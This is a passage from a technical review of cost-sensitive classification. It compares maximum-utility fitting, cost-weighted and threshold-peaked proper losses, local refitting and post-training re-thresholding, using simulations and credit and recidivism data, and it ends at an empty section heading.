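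In *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, Lieli and White show that a model fitted by maximum likelihood can cross the decision threshold in the wrong place. In their example, a single feature is spread evenly between −3 and 6, and the true probability crosses the threshold once. They fit a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression and cannot match the shape of the true curve. Maximum likelihood fits the model to the whole range, and the resulting decisions are wrong when the feature is between about 0.75 and 2.5, which is almost a fifth of cases. Maximum utility fits the same model so that it crosses the threshold almost exactly where the true probability does. Its probabilities are poor elsewhere, so a team with a different threshold could not rely on them.

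Elliott and Lieli prove, under fairly general conditions, that the expected utility of a directly fitted rule approaches the highest the chosen model allows as the amount of data grows, whether or not the model contains the best possible rule. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this guarantee. If the model of p(x) is correct, both methods approach the best possible rule, but maximum likelihood usually needs less data.

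### The gain in simulations

Elliott and Lieli compared the two methods on two simulated processes. In the cubic process, x is uniform between −2.5 and 2.5 and the log odds are −0.5x + 0.2x³. They trained on 75 observations and used two thresholds, a constant 0.5 and one that rises slowly with x. In the two-feature process, the log odds are a complicated function of the sum of the features, which no polynomial logistic model can reproduce. They trained on 500 observations with a threshold of 0.75. In one variant, the stakes are three times as high in the center of the data as elsewhere. The probability crosses the threshold three times in every case.

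Each simulation was repeated 500 times, and the rules were evaluated on 5,000 new observations. The table gives each rule's utility as a percentage of the utility available to someone who knows p(x).

| Method | Cubic process, c = 0.5 | Cubic process, rising c | Two features, equal stakes | Two features, higher stakes in center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, linear | 37.0 | 11.6 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
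| Likelihood, cubic | 73.1 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 34.2 |
| Likelihood, model chosen by test | 52.7 | 36.0 | 60.1 | 33.0 |
| Maximum utility, linear | 50.3 | 31.9 | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| Maximum utility, cubic | 67.1 | 61.3 | 81.4 | 71.9 |
| Maximum utility, model chosen by test | 61.5 | 53.7 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| Kernel estimate of p(x) | 49.2 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

In the cubic process with c = 0.5, the linear model gets 37% of the available utility with maximum likelihood and 50% with maximum utility. The right policy is to act when x is between −1.58 and 0 or above 1.58. With unlimited data, the linear likelihood fit acts whenever x is positive, which is wrong everywhere between −1.58 and 1.58, and gets about 34% of the available utility. A linear rule that acts only above 1.58 is wrong only between −1.58 and 0, and gets about 67%. In the simulations of Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, log loss, the Brier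 score and four other losses all gave the same estimate for this process, so switching between those losses would not have helped.

With the correct cubic model, likelihood does better than maximum utility, by 73% to 67%. But a team would rarely know that its model was correct, and here a standard test rejects the incorrect linear model in only about a third of samples. Elliott and Lieli therefore also let a test choose the model. For maximum utility, they tested whether the cubic terms raise utility, and this test rejects the linear model in almost two thirds of samples. When the team has to find the right model through such tests, likelihood loses its advantage, getting 53% to maximum utility's 62%.

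The gap is larger in the two-feature process, where every logistic model is wrong but a cubic rule can still reproduce all the crossings. The best likelihood result is 60% and the best maximum utility result is 81%. With higher stakes in the center, these fall to 34% and 72%. Adding cubic terms barely raises the likelihood results, because their coefficients are chosen to improve the overall fit. Even the linear maximum utility rule does better than the cubic likelihood model.

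The kernel method estimates p(x) by averaging the outcomes of nearby observations, so it assumes no formula for p(x) and does not use the threshold during training. With 75 observations, it does worse than both cubic models. In the two-feature process, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the best likelihood model and the best maximum utility rule. A more flexible model can recover much of the gain without using c in training, though it does not recover all of it in these simulations.

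These percentages of available utility make small differences in accuracy look large. In the cubic process with c = 0.5, even someone who knew p(x) would be right only about 59% of the time. With the rising threshold, the linear likelihood model is right in 53% of cases and gets 12% of the available utility, while the cubic model is right in 57% and gets 67%. Elliott and Lieli also chose processes in which p(x) crosses the threshold several times, which are difficult for simple models.

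### Overfitting and the search for the best rule

On its own training data, the cubic maximum utility rule gets 226% of the utility available to someone who knows p(x), compared with 67% on new data. A figure above 100% means the rule is fitting chance patterns in the sample. The cubic likelihood model overfits less, with 139% on training data and 73% on new data. More data reduces overfitting but does not remove it. In the two-feature process, with 500 training observations, the maximum utility rule gets 135% on training data and 81% on new data.

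Su compares this problem to the overfitting of the perceptron, an early type of linear classifier. A sufficiently flexible rule can classify every training example correctly. The total loss from errors is then zero whatever b(x) and c(x) are, so they no longer affect training. Large neural networks can often fit their training labels perfectly, and minimizing the loss from training errors then gives no reason to prefer a rule suited to c = 0.05 over one suited to c = 0.5.

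Su's remedy is to fit the best rule in each of several classes, such as linear, quadratic and cubic rules, subtract a penalty for each class's ability to fit noise, and choose the class with the highest penalized utility. One penalty comes from a worst-case bound that holds for any distribution of the data, but it is too strict to be useful here. By Su's formula, with two features and 500 observations, the penalty equals 54% of the highest conceivable utility for linear rules and 89% for cubic ones. Using the full version of this penalty, Su never selected the cubic rule in 500 repetitions of the two-feature process.

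Other penalties use the data to measure overfitting. One splits the sample in half and finds the rule whose utility differs most between the halves. Another gives the observations random signs and measures how well the best rule in the class can fit them. Su tested these penalties on the same two processes, with 500 and 1,000 training observations and a slightly different distribution of x in the cubic process. The table gives the results for two features as a percentage of the available utility. AIC (Akaike's information criterion) is a standard way to choose between likelihood models.

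| Method | Equal stakes, 500 | Equal stakes, 1,000 | Higher stakes in center, 500 | Higher stakes in center, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility, random-sign penalty | 69.5 | 72.0 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| Logistic model chosen by AIC | 60.1 | 59.7 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| Support vector machine | 26.9 | 25.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Doubling the data helps the maximum utility rule but not the misspecified logistic model. The support vector machine also fits a decision boundary directly, but it treats both errors as equally bad and so estimates where p(x) crosses 0.5. The threshold here is 0.75, and the support vector machine does far worse than maximum likelihood. A team that fits the decision directly therefore needs to be sure of its threshold.

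When the logistic model is correct, direct fitting uses data inefficiently. In the cubic process with c = 0.5, the model chosen by AIC gets 94% of the available utility with 500 observations and 97% with 1,000. The maximum utility rule with the random-sign penalty gets 67% and 72% at the same sample sizes.

Part of this shortfall may come from the difficulty of finding the best coefficients. A small change in θ usually changes no decisions, so utility stays flat until a decision changes, and then it jumps. Gradient-based training methods cannot work on such a function. Finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem. Elliott and Lieli used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the coefficients and sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as the search continues.

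A search of this kind can end before it finds the best rule. In the two-feature process with equal stakes and 500 observations, Elliott and Lieli's cubic rule gets 81% of the available utility, but Su's gets 68% before any penalty. The two studies' likelihood results for this process agree to within a percentage point, so the data are unlikely to explain the difference. Su ran simulated annealing with MATLAB's default settings, and an incomplete search is a plausible explanation.

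More reliable methods exist for smaller problems. *Best Subset Binary Prediction* (Chen and Lee, 2016) limits the number of features in a maximum score rule and rewrites the search as a mixed integer optimization problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the best rule, or an approximate one with a known limit on its error. But a neural network with millions of parameters needs a loss that gradient descent can reduce.

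### A lender's profits

Lieli and White tested maximum utility on loan data from 1,000 customers of a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of whom defaulted. The lender approves a loan when the probability of repayment is above c, where C_FP is now the loss from a default and C_FN the profit forgone by refusing a borrower who would have repaid. Both depend on the loan's length and size, so the threshold does too. Lieli and White assume that the bank recovers 95% of the smallest loans after a default but only 50% of the largest.

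They fitted each rule to 600 borrowers, tested it on the other 400, and repeated this with 250 random splits. The features were the terms of the loan and the borrower's credit history and checking account balance. One logistic regression used a constant threshold, chosen to approve as many training applicants as the varying threshold did. The table gives average results on the test borrowers, with profit measured relative to an investment in government bonds.

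| Rule | Approved | Repaid, among approved | Profit per applicant (German marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, constant threshold | 44.7% | 87.5% | −4.30 |
| Logistic regression, varying threshold | 44.5% | 86.9% | 9.41 |
| Maximum utility, varying threshold | 45.4% | 85.7% | 16.12 |

Maximum utility earns the highest profit, although more of its approved loans default. The cost of a default depends on the loan's size and terms, so the number of defaults is a poor measure of profit. About two thirds of the improvement, 13.71 marks out of 20.42, comes from the varying threshold, which requires no change to training. Fitting the decision directly adds the remaining 6.71 marks. It appears to add 31.61 marks on the training data, so most of that gain is overfitting.

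The figures warrant caution for several reasons. The data do not include interest rates, so Lieli and White used government bond yields plus ten percentage points. The sample contains only applicants the bank had approved, and the results were sensitive to how the data were split. The two methods also differ in the form of their decision rules, not only in how they are trained. The maximum utility rule compares a linear score with c(x), while logistic regression first converts its score into a probability. When c(x) varies, the two forms allow slightly different sets of rules, so some of the 6.71 marks could come from that difference.

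### Weighted losses that a gradient can reduce

A common way around the search problem is to keep the costs and replace the step with a convex curve. Let f(x) be a score that leads to a flag when it is positive. Training minimizes the average of

w · φ(−y·f(x)),

where w is C_FN for a harmful message and C_FP for a harmless one. In terms of the threshold, the weights are b(x)(1 − c(x)) and b(x)c(x). Choosing φ(z) = ln(1 + e^z) gives a weighted logistic regression, and φ(z) = e^z gives a weighted form of boosting. The hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 + z), gives a weighted support vector machine. Neural networks can use these losses too.

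For the logistic version, a short calculation shows why the sign of f gives the right decision. A message with true probability p has an expected loss of

p·C_FN·ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p)·C_FP·ln(1 + e^f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(c/(1 − c)),

which is positive exactly when p is above c. The weights have moved the threshold from c to zero on the scale of f, or to 0.5 if the team converts f into a probability.

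A theorem extends this to scores that are only close to the best one. Excess cost here means the cost of a rule's decisions beyond that of the best possible rule, and excess loss means its weighted training loss beyond the lowest that any function could reach, both in expectation. Under mild conditions,

excess cost ≤ C × (excess loss)^r,

where C is a constant. For the hinge loss, r = 1. For the logistic and exponential losses, r = (α + 1)/(α + 2), where α describes how rare borderline messages are. Specifically, the share of messages whose true probability is within u of the threshold must be at most a constant times u^α. With no assumption about borderline messages, α is 0 and r is ½, the same square root as in the bound for unweighted log loss. If the share is proportional to u, α is 1 and r is ⅔. As borderline messages become rarer, r approaches 1.

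The proof for the logistic loss separates messages by their distance from the threshold. Wrong decisions on messages close to the threshold matter little, and a larger α means there are fewer such messages. For messages further away, a score on the wrong side of zero raises the expected loss by at least a constant times (p − c)², so a classifier with a small excess loss can make few of these mistakes. Balancing the two groups gives r.

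The theorem compares a score with the best function of any kind, including functions the model cannot represent. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the resulting bound on excess cost has two parts. The first shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n as the sample size n grows. The second depends on the gap between the model's lowest possible loss and the lowest loss of any function, and more data does not reduce it. So the theorem does not guarantee the best decision rule within a restricted class, which is the rule maximum utility is designed to find.

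An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a service gets equal numbers of messages from accounts with 0, 1 and 10 earlier violations, and c is 0.05. Fitted with unlimited data, a logistic regression whose only feature is the number of earlier violations gives the following probabilities.

| Earlier violations | True probability of harm | Unweighted fit (threshold 0.05) | Weighted fit (threshold 0.5) |
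|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The service should flag every message except those from accounts with no violations. The linear score "violations minus 0.5" does exactly that, and direct fitting would find an equivalent rule. But both logistic fits flag everything, which raises the expected cost by 32%. Accounts with 10 violations pull the fitted line almost flat between 0 and 1, and the weights do not correct this. (A different threshold on either score would, since both rank the messages correctly.)

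A neural network that grows with the data can get closer and closer to the best function, so the gap shrinks. With the hinge loss and the right network size, the excess cost falls at nearly the best rate that any method can guarantee. That rate can still be extremely slow when there are many features. If p(x) has two bounded derivatives, α is 1 and there are 100 features, halving the bound takes almost 100 million times as much data, even ignoring logarithmic factors. A network may do much better on real text than in this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

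A practical test of weighted losses uses records of 11,181 defendants in Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organization ProPublica. About a third of the defendants reoffended. The decision is whether to detain a defendant before trial. The costs depend on the alleged crime and the length of detention, and most are doubled for African-American defendants. The table gives the total cost of decisions for defendants in the test set, where lower is better.

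| Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6,680 | 5,909 | 12% |
| Linear model, hinge loss | 7,111 | 5,797 | 18% |
| Two-layer network, logistic loss | 6,521 | 5,994 | 8% |
| Two-layer network, hinge loss | 6,256 | 5,442 | 13% |

Weighting lowers the cost for every model. In the logistic regression, it adds 28 people who reoffended and 38 who did not to those detained. The weighted network with the hinge loss has the lowest cost but also the lowest AUROC, 0.64. The unweighted network with the logistic loss has the highest AUROC, 0.70, so a team that chose its model by AUROC would have picked it, even though its cost is 20% higher.

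The data leave out defendants who were not released long enough to observe, so the results may not hold for everyone who comes before a judge. The unweighted models also keep a threshold of 0.5, so the comparison cannot separate the saving due to a better fit from the saving due to a threshold that reflects the costs.

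## Do cost weights make training concentrate on the threshold?

Cost weights move a classifier's threshold by an exact amount that is simple to calculate. If the model is misspecified, they also change the fit, but they don't make it especially accurate near the deployment threshold, c. Log loss with cost weights gives more weight to low thresholds than to high ones, wherever c lies among the low ones. Concentrating on c requires a loss that gives the most weight to c, and such losses use fewer of the examples and are harder to minimize.

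### How reweighting moves a threshold to 0.5

Many learning algorithms assign each item to the class that looks more likely, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A team that needs another threshold can leave the algorithm alone and change the mix of its training data. Elkan proves what the mix should be. If the algorithm uses the threshold p₀ and the costs call for c, the team should multiply the number of harmless examples by

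[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

When p₀ is 0.5, the second factor is 1, so the multiplier is c/(1 − c), which equals C_FP/C_FN. For c = 0.05, the multiplier is 1/19.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless messages. Keeping one in 19 of the harmless messages leaves about 5,211. For any given kind of message, this multiplies the odds of harm by 19. A message with a true risk of 0.05 goes from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds, or a probability of 0.5. A risk of 0.02 becomes 0.28, and 0.10 becomes 0.68. A threshold of 0.5 on the new data therefore makes the same decisions as 0.05 on the original data.

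The team can also keep every message and give each harmless one a weight of 1/19, or duplicate each harmful message 19 times. Vinciotti and Hand see drawbacks in resampling, because deleting examples discards information and duplicating them does not capture how varied the rare class is.

With log loss, cost weights produce the constant shift in log odds derived earlier. If harmful examples count ρ times as much as harmless ones, the log odds of the ideal score rise by ln ρ, which is 2.94 for ρ = 19. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses such weights for a probe that reads the internal state of a language-model agent. It also gives a formula for converting a weighted score s back to a probability, s/(ρ − (ρ − 1)s). But a probe fitted to limited data may not follow the ideal score, so the paper's protocol still chooses the threshold on validation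 data.

If a logistic regression is correctly specified and has enough data, cost weights raise its intercept by 2.94 and leave the other coefficients unchanged. Its decisions then match those of the plug-in rule.

Elkan argues that changing the mix also has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A Bayesian classifier models harmful and harmless messages separately, then combines the two models using the share of harmful messages. Resampling changes only that share. A decision tree grows by choosing the splits that best separate the classes. If the algorithm measures the impurity of a group by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of harmful messages in the group, resampling does not change the splits. With other common measures, the effect is usually small. Pruning is much more sensitive to resampling. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are and applying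 c to the resulting probabilities. The argument does not cover a misspecified logistic regression, whose coefficients can change with the weights.

### Why balancing the classes sets the wrong threshold

Teams often delete harmless examples until the two classes are equal in size. If a share π of the original data is harmful, this multiplies the number of harmless examples by π/(1 − π). By Elkan's formula, a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced data corresponds to a threshold of π on the original data. The classifier therefore flags every message that is riskier than average, regardless of the error costs.

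If a team considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false flag, c is 0.05. When 1% of its data are harmful, balancing sets the threshold at 0.01, as if a miss were 99 times as bad, and the classifier wrongly flags messages with risks between 1% and 5%. When 20% of the data are harmful, perhaps because users reported the messages, balancing sets the threshold at 0.2, as if a miss were only four times as bad, and the classifier wrongly lets through messages with risks between 5% and 20%.

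Vinciotti and Hand object that balancing confuses class sizes with the seriousness of the errors, which "need have no relationship at all." *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* credits Maloof with observing that imbalance and unequal costs are separate problems with very similar remedies, which makes the confusion understandable. A team can still train on balanced data, for example to save computing time, if it afterwards converts the scores back or chooses the threshold on representative data.

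### What cost weights do to log loss

The threshold weight function ν(c) gives the weight that a loss puts on each threshold c, so it shows where cost-weighted log loss concentrates. Let c₀ be the threshold that the costs imply, and suppose harmful examples have weight 1 − c₀ and harmless ones have weight c₀. If the model outputs s, the loss is −(1 − c₀)·ln s on a harmful example and −c₀·ln(1 − s) on a harmless one.

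Because the weights shift the ideal output, s is not itself an estimate of the probability of harm. An output s stands for the probability q that satisfies

s = (1 − c₀)q / D(q), where D(q) = (1 − c₀)q + c₀(1 − q).

Putting this into the loss on a harmful message gives

−(1 − c₀)·[ln(1 − c₀) + ln q − ln D(q)].

D(q) rises with slope 1 − 2c₀, so the slope of the loss is

−(1 − c₀)·[1/q − (1 − 2c₀)/D(q)] = −c₀(1 − c₀) / (q·D(q)).

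The last step uses the fact that D(q) − (1 − 2c₀)q = c₀. For any proper loss, the slope on a harmful message is −(1 − q)·ν(q), and therefore

ν(c) = c₀(1 − c₀) / [c(1 − c)·D(c)].

The only difference from ordinary log loss is the factor c₀(1 − c₀)/D(c). For c₀ = 0.05, this factor is close to 0.95 for thresholds near 0, 0.5 at c = 0.05, and close to 0.05 for thresholds near 1. It always decreases as c increases, so it has no peak at 0.05 or anywhere else.

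The cost-weighted log loss usefully favors low thresholds, as the asymmetric loss As1 of Elliott and colleagues does, and gives 0.05 about 9.5 times as much weight as 0.95. But it also gives more weight to thresholds far below 0.05. A threshold of 0.01 counts 7.7 times as much as 0.05, compared with 4.8 times under ordinary log loss. Training may therefore make a misspecified model less accurate around 0.05 in order to better distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 10,000, even though that distinction changes no decision.

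Weighted log loss may not find the best boundary even when the model can draw it. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) proves this for linear models. It also proves that weighted hinge loss, which is designed for the decision itself and does not estimate probabilities, finds the boundary with enough data if the model class contains it and meets a mild technical condition.

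In their experiments, the difference between weighted log loss and weighted hinge loss was small. They trained linear models on 500 examples at a time, counted a miss as five times as bad as a false positive, and averaged the costs over 100 runs. On synthetic data, the average cost was 0.364 with weighted log loss and 0.353 with weighted hinge loss. On the German credit data, the average costs were 0.627 and 0.625, a difference well within the margin of error.

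### Losses with a peak at the threshold

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, propose fitting the loss to the threshold by choosing ν directly. They use the shape of the beta distribution,

ν(c) = c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives log loss, and setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score. To target a particular threshold, a team chooses positive α and β so that α/(α + β) equals that threshold. Increasing both in proportion narrows the peak in the weight, and in the limit all the weight is at the threshold, as in maximum utility estimation.

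The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. For a model whose output is a logistic function of a score z, as in logistic regression and most neural classifiers, Sharma gives the derivative of the loss with respect to z as

(q − y)·ν(q)·q(1 − q),

where y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. Under log loss the last two factors cancel, leaving q − y. Any other proper loss multiplies this by ν(q)·q(1 − q), which is also the weight per unit of log odds. For the beta family the multiplier is q^α·(1 − q)^β, and it is highest at q = α/(α + β). The table gives the multiplier for several losses relative to its value at 0.05.

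| Loss | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss with cost weights for c₀ = 0.05 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Brier | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1 | 1.89 | 5.26 |
| Beta, α = 2, β = 38 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Beta, α = 10, β = 190 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

The earlier example of accounts with 0, 1 and 10 violations shows what a peak can change. At c = 0.05, the service should flag the accounts with 1 or 10 violations. The next table gives the probabilities from a logistic regression fitted with unlimited data under three losses, after converting the cost-weighted scores back to probabilities.

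| Earlier violations | True probability | Log loss | Cost-weighted log loss | Beta, α = 2, β = 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | over 0.999 |

Cost weights barely change the fit, so the service still flags every account. The beta-shaped loss gives the right decision for every account. It does so by fitting badly wrong scores to the accounts with 10 violations, since it gives almost no weight to thresholds between 0.30 and 1. A second team with a threshold of 0.5 could not use these scores.

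Buja and colleagues tried the method on a case where the true boundaries are straight lines that fan out from a corner of a square. The probability at each point depends on its angle from the horizontal axis, so the boundary for 0.5 runs at 45 degrees and the boundary for 0.3 at 27 degrees. A logistic regression with two features always has parallel lines of equal probability. When the model was fitted to 4,000 simulated points with log loss, its 0.3 boundary was roughly parallel to the 45-degree line. With a beta-shaped weight centered on 0.3, its 0.3 boundary was close to the true one.

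They also used a standard dataset on diabetes among Pima Indians, with 724 usable records. They randomly split the records 400 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On half of the splits they fitted an ordinary logistic regression, and on the other half they used a beta-shaped loss centered on 0.9. The beta-shaped loss led to significantly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline improvement at 0.9, and slightly higher costs at 0.5. The gains came where the loss had most of its weight, but they were clear only at 0.95.

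Teams seldom know their costs exactly, which is a reason to avoid an infinitely narrow peak even when data are plentiful. Buja and colleagues suggest spreading the weight over the range of thresholds that the uncertainty allows. For instance, a team that puts the cost ratio between 10 and 40 has a threshold between about 0.02 and 0.09.

### Refitting near the threshold

In a 2003 article in *The American Statistician*, David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti arrived at a similar method through different reasoning. They argued that examples near the relevant boundary should count for more in training, because examples far from it are at best irrelevant to the decision and can mislead the fit. Nobody knows where the boundary is before fitting a model, so the method alternates between locating the boundary and refitting the model. *dalr* implements the method in the statistics language R.

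1. Fit an ordinary logistic regression and compute the estimated probability q for every training example.
2. Give each example a weight that depends on q − c, using a bell curve or another window function that is highest at zero.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of examples.
4. Refit the logistic regression with these weights and compute new values of q.
5. Return to step 2. By default the program reweights and refits three times.

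The final model flags a message when its estimate q is above the threshold c. Unlike cost weights, these weights don't depend on the label. A harmful and a harmless message with the same q count equally, and both count for little if q is far from c.

When c is low, the window has to be narrow to concentrate training near the threshold. The example in the documentation uses c = 0.3 and a bell curve with a bandwidth of 0.2. At c = 0.05, a message with an estimated risk of 0.001 would still get 97% of the maximum weight from that curve, so most harmless traffic would count almost in full. A bandwidth of 0.02 reduces that weight to about 5% of the maximum.

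Buja and colleagues show that Hand and Vinciotti's method amounts to minimizing a proper loss with a bell-shaped ν. This link depends on keeping the weights fixed while the model refits, as the program's source code does in *R/dalr.R*. Sharma warns that multiplying the Brier score by a weight that changes with the prediction does not in general give a proper loss. A model could then lower its loss by moving scores away from c to where the weight is small. If the window around 0.05 is narrow, a model that gives every message a score of 0.5 has a loss of almost zero. A developer who adds such a window to a neural network's loss should therefore either treat the weights as constants when computing gradients or derive the loss from ν.

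Vinciotti and Hand tested the local method on three sets of British credit data. The largest had 21,618 personal loans from 1995 and 1996, with 16 features from the application form, and 11% of borrowers fell at least three months behind. The second had 782 credit card customers, with eight features describing their past behavior, and 10% belonged to the target class. The third had 6,892 customers who had already defaulted on a loan, with 11 features, and 10% spent more than a month in the bank's collections process.

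Across a range of cost ratios, the local model usually had a lower total cost than a single ordinary logistic regression on all three datasets, though not at every threshold. Both models used the threshold that the costs implied, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fit. The tests on defendants in Broward County could not isolate that effect.

This evidence has limits for harm classifiers. Vinciotti and Hand plot only the difference in cost between the two models, so the relative saving is unclear. The plots center on thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, which are higher than rare and serious harms would call for. The models are linear scorecards with at most 16 features, much simpler than a language model. However, Vinciotti and Hand expect the method to matter more when one class is rare. The rare examples may then all lie in a small region where the global fit tends to be most accurate,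 and the decision boundary may not run through that region.

### The price of a narrow peak

A narrower peak concentrates the weight on fewer examples. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the service's million messages have a risk of 0.05 and the rest have a risk of about 0.0005. Under log loss, every message has the same multiplier. Under the beta-shaped loss with α = 2 and β = 38, the 10,000 riskier messages have about 94% of the total weight, despite being only 1% of the data. They include only 500 of the 1,000 harmful messages, so the fit depends mainly on half of an already scarce class. This makes the estimates noisier, and a badly chosen width could add more error through variance than it removes through bias. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing the width by cross-validation, using the cost-weighted error of decisions at c as the criterion.

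Peaked losses are also harder to minimize. Log loss in a logistic regression is convex, so any minimum a search finds is the best one, and cost weights preserve this property. Buja and colleagues prove that a beta-shaped loss with a logistic output is convex only when α and β both lie between −1 and 0. Even the Brier score falls outside this range and is not convex. Nor is any beta-shaped loss with its peak between 0 and 1, because such a peak requires α and β to be positive. Sharma therefore started every fit from three different points and kept the one with the lowest training loss, but notes that even this does not guarantee the best fit for any loss except log loss.

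Training can also stall if a new neural classifier starts with all its scores near 0.5. With α = 2 and β = 38, the multiplier for a message with a score of 0.5 is hundreds of millions of times smaller than for one with a score of 0.05, so the classifier receives almost no gradient, even from harmless messages that it scores far too high. Starting from an ordinary log-loss fit, as Hand and Vinciotti do, avoids this problem.

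Buja and colleagues find that the estimates are more stable if the fitted probabilities rise less steeply around c than the true ones, so that the model overestimates risks below c and underestimates those above it. Shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept pushes the fit in this direction. An overfitted model's probabilities tend to rise too steeply, which worsens both the variance and the lack of convexity.

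A compromise is to mix a peaked loss with one that covers every threshold. Sharma requires a minimum weight at all thresholds, which keeps the loss strictly proper and preserves some accuracy away from the peak. In Sharma's simulations, this uniform minimum made up half the total weight, so the losses were only mildly concentrated.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses a similar mixture for forecasts of a continuous quantity. Its training loss combines an ordinary score for the whole forecast with a score that counts only outcomes above a chosen value, and a parameter γ sets the emphasis on the second score. Without the ordinary score, the loss would not penalize poor forecasts of lower values. However, the method concentrates on extreme outcomes rather than on a probability at which someone acts.

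Other recent work uses peaked weights only for evaluation. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores the probabilities of success that AI agents report at each step of a task, and one of its scores has a beta-shaped weight with α = 2 and β = 4. Sharma does train with threshold-weighted losses, but states that the results are not evidence about neural networks.

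Neural networks may also have less to gain. Buja and colleagues expect peaked losses to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models that can follow the true probabilities more closely. Finocchiaro and colleagues saw a similar pattern with losses that take costs into account. When they replaced their linear model with a four-layer network, the hinge-type losses were still best or nearly best, but their lead shrank.

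## When is it enough to move the threshold after training?

A team with a trained classifier can keep its score and choose a new threshold on held-out data. This re-thresholding needs no retraining and estimates only one number, so threshold-targeted training is worthwhile only if it performs better. Most comparisons described so far used a weaker benchmark, the plug-in rule, which applies c to the unadjusted score. Re-thresholding can correct for scores that are too high or too low, but not for a model that ranks safer messages above riskier ones.

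### Why the right order is enough

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Let f₁(x) be the share of harmful messages that have features x, and f₀(x) the share of harmless messages that do. By the lemma, if a rule flags a message when f₁(x) > t·f₀(x), for some cutoff t, no other rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

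To see why, compare this rule with any other. Messages that only the first rule flags have f₁ > t·f₀, and messages that only the other rule flags have f₁ ≤ t·f₀. Adding up over both groups gives

TPR − TPR′ ≥ t·(FPR − FPR′),

where the primes mark the other rule. If the other rule's false-positive rate is no higher, the right side is at least zero, so its detection rate can't be higher either.

Bayes' rule links this to the true probability of harm p:

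p/(1 − p) = [π/(1 − π)] · [f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

The share of harmful traffic, π, is the same for every message, so f₁/f₀ rises strictly with p, and a cutoff on one is equivalent to a cutoff on the other. If a score is s = g(p), where g is any strictly increasing function, then s is above g(k) exactly when p is above k. Every threshold on s therefore gives the highest detection rate possible at its false-positive rate, and the threshold g(c) gives the lowest expected cost for a team whose costs imply a cutoff of c on p. This holds even if the score is badly calibrated, for example if g(0.05) = 0.6. The team doesn't need to know g, because it can find the best threshold by comparing costs on held-out data.

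A team with a single c needs even less. Every message with p above c must score higher than every message with p below c, but the order within each group doesn't matter. Some threshold on the score makes every decision correctly if and only if the score meets this condition.

### How much re-thresholding recovers in the simulations

With one feature x, a linear score θx ranks messages by x if θ is positive and in reverse if θ is negative. The size of θ changes the probabilities but not the order. In the large-sample simulations of Elliott and colleagues, six losses gave different values of θ, but within each process all six values had the same sign, so they ranked all cases identically. The losses led to different decisions only because the same threshold was applied to scores on different scales.

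In their process 4, the true probability rises steadily with x, so moving the threshold on any of the six fits gives perfect decisions at every c. For example, at c = 0.75, the log-loss fit gives a probability of 0.63 at the correct cutoff for x, and the spherical fit gives 0.69. Replacing each fit's threshold of 0.75 with its own value removes all its wrong decisions.

The cubic process of Elliott and Lieli is harder. Its true probability rises with x, falls between about −0.91 and 0.91, and then rises again, so no linear score ranks all cases correctly. With unlimited data, the best linear rule gets about two thirds of the available utility, and moving the threshold of the plug-in rule's logistic regression from 0.5 to about 0.59 produces that same rule. Fitting a linear rule directly would then do no better, and getting the remaining third requires a curved score.

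Small samples complicate this a little. With 120 observations from this process, the middle 80% of the log-loss slope estimates span 0.32 around a median of 0.22. If the estimates are roughly normal, about 4% of samples give a negative slope, which makes the score rank cases in reverse. Choosing the threshold also takes some data. Still, Elliott and Lieli compared direct fitting with plug-in rules, not with a re-thresholded likelihood fit, so the gain they report for linear rules probably overstates what direct fitting would add for a team that re-thresholds anyway.

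Moving the threshold could also achieve some or all of the gains reported in some other papers. In Lieli and White's probit example, the true probability crosses the threshold once, so a new threshold on the probit score would correct the whole error. Part of the advantage of Vinciotti and Hand's local model may likewise come from a better level rather than a better ranking, since they didn't re-threshold either of their models. In Buja and colleagues' example with fan-shaped boundaries, logistic regression put the boundary at the wrong angle, which a new threshold can't correct because it only moves a straight boundary parallel to itself.

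### Four types of message

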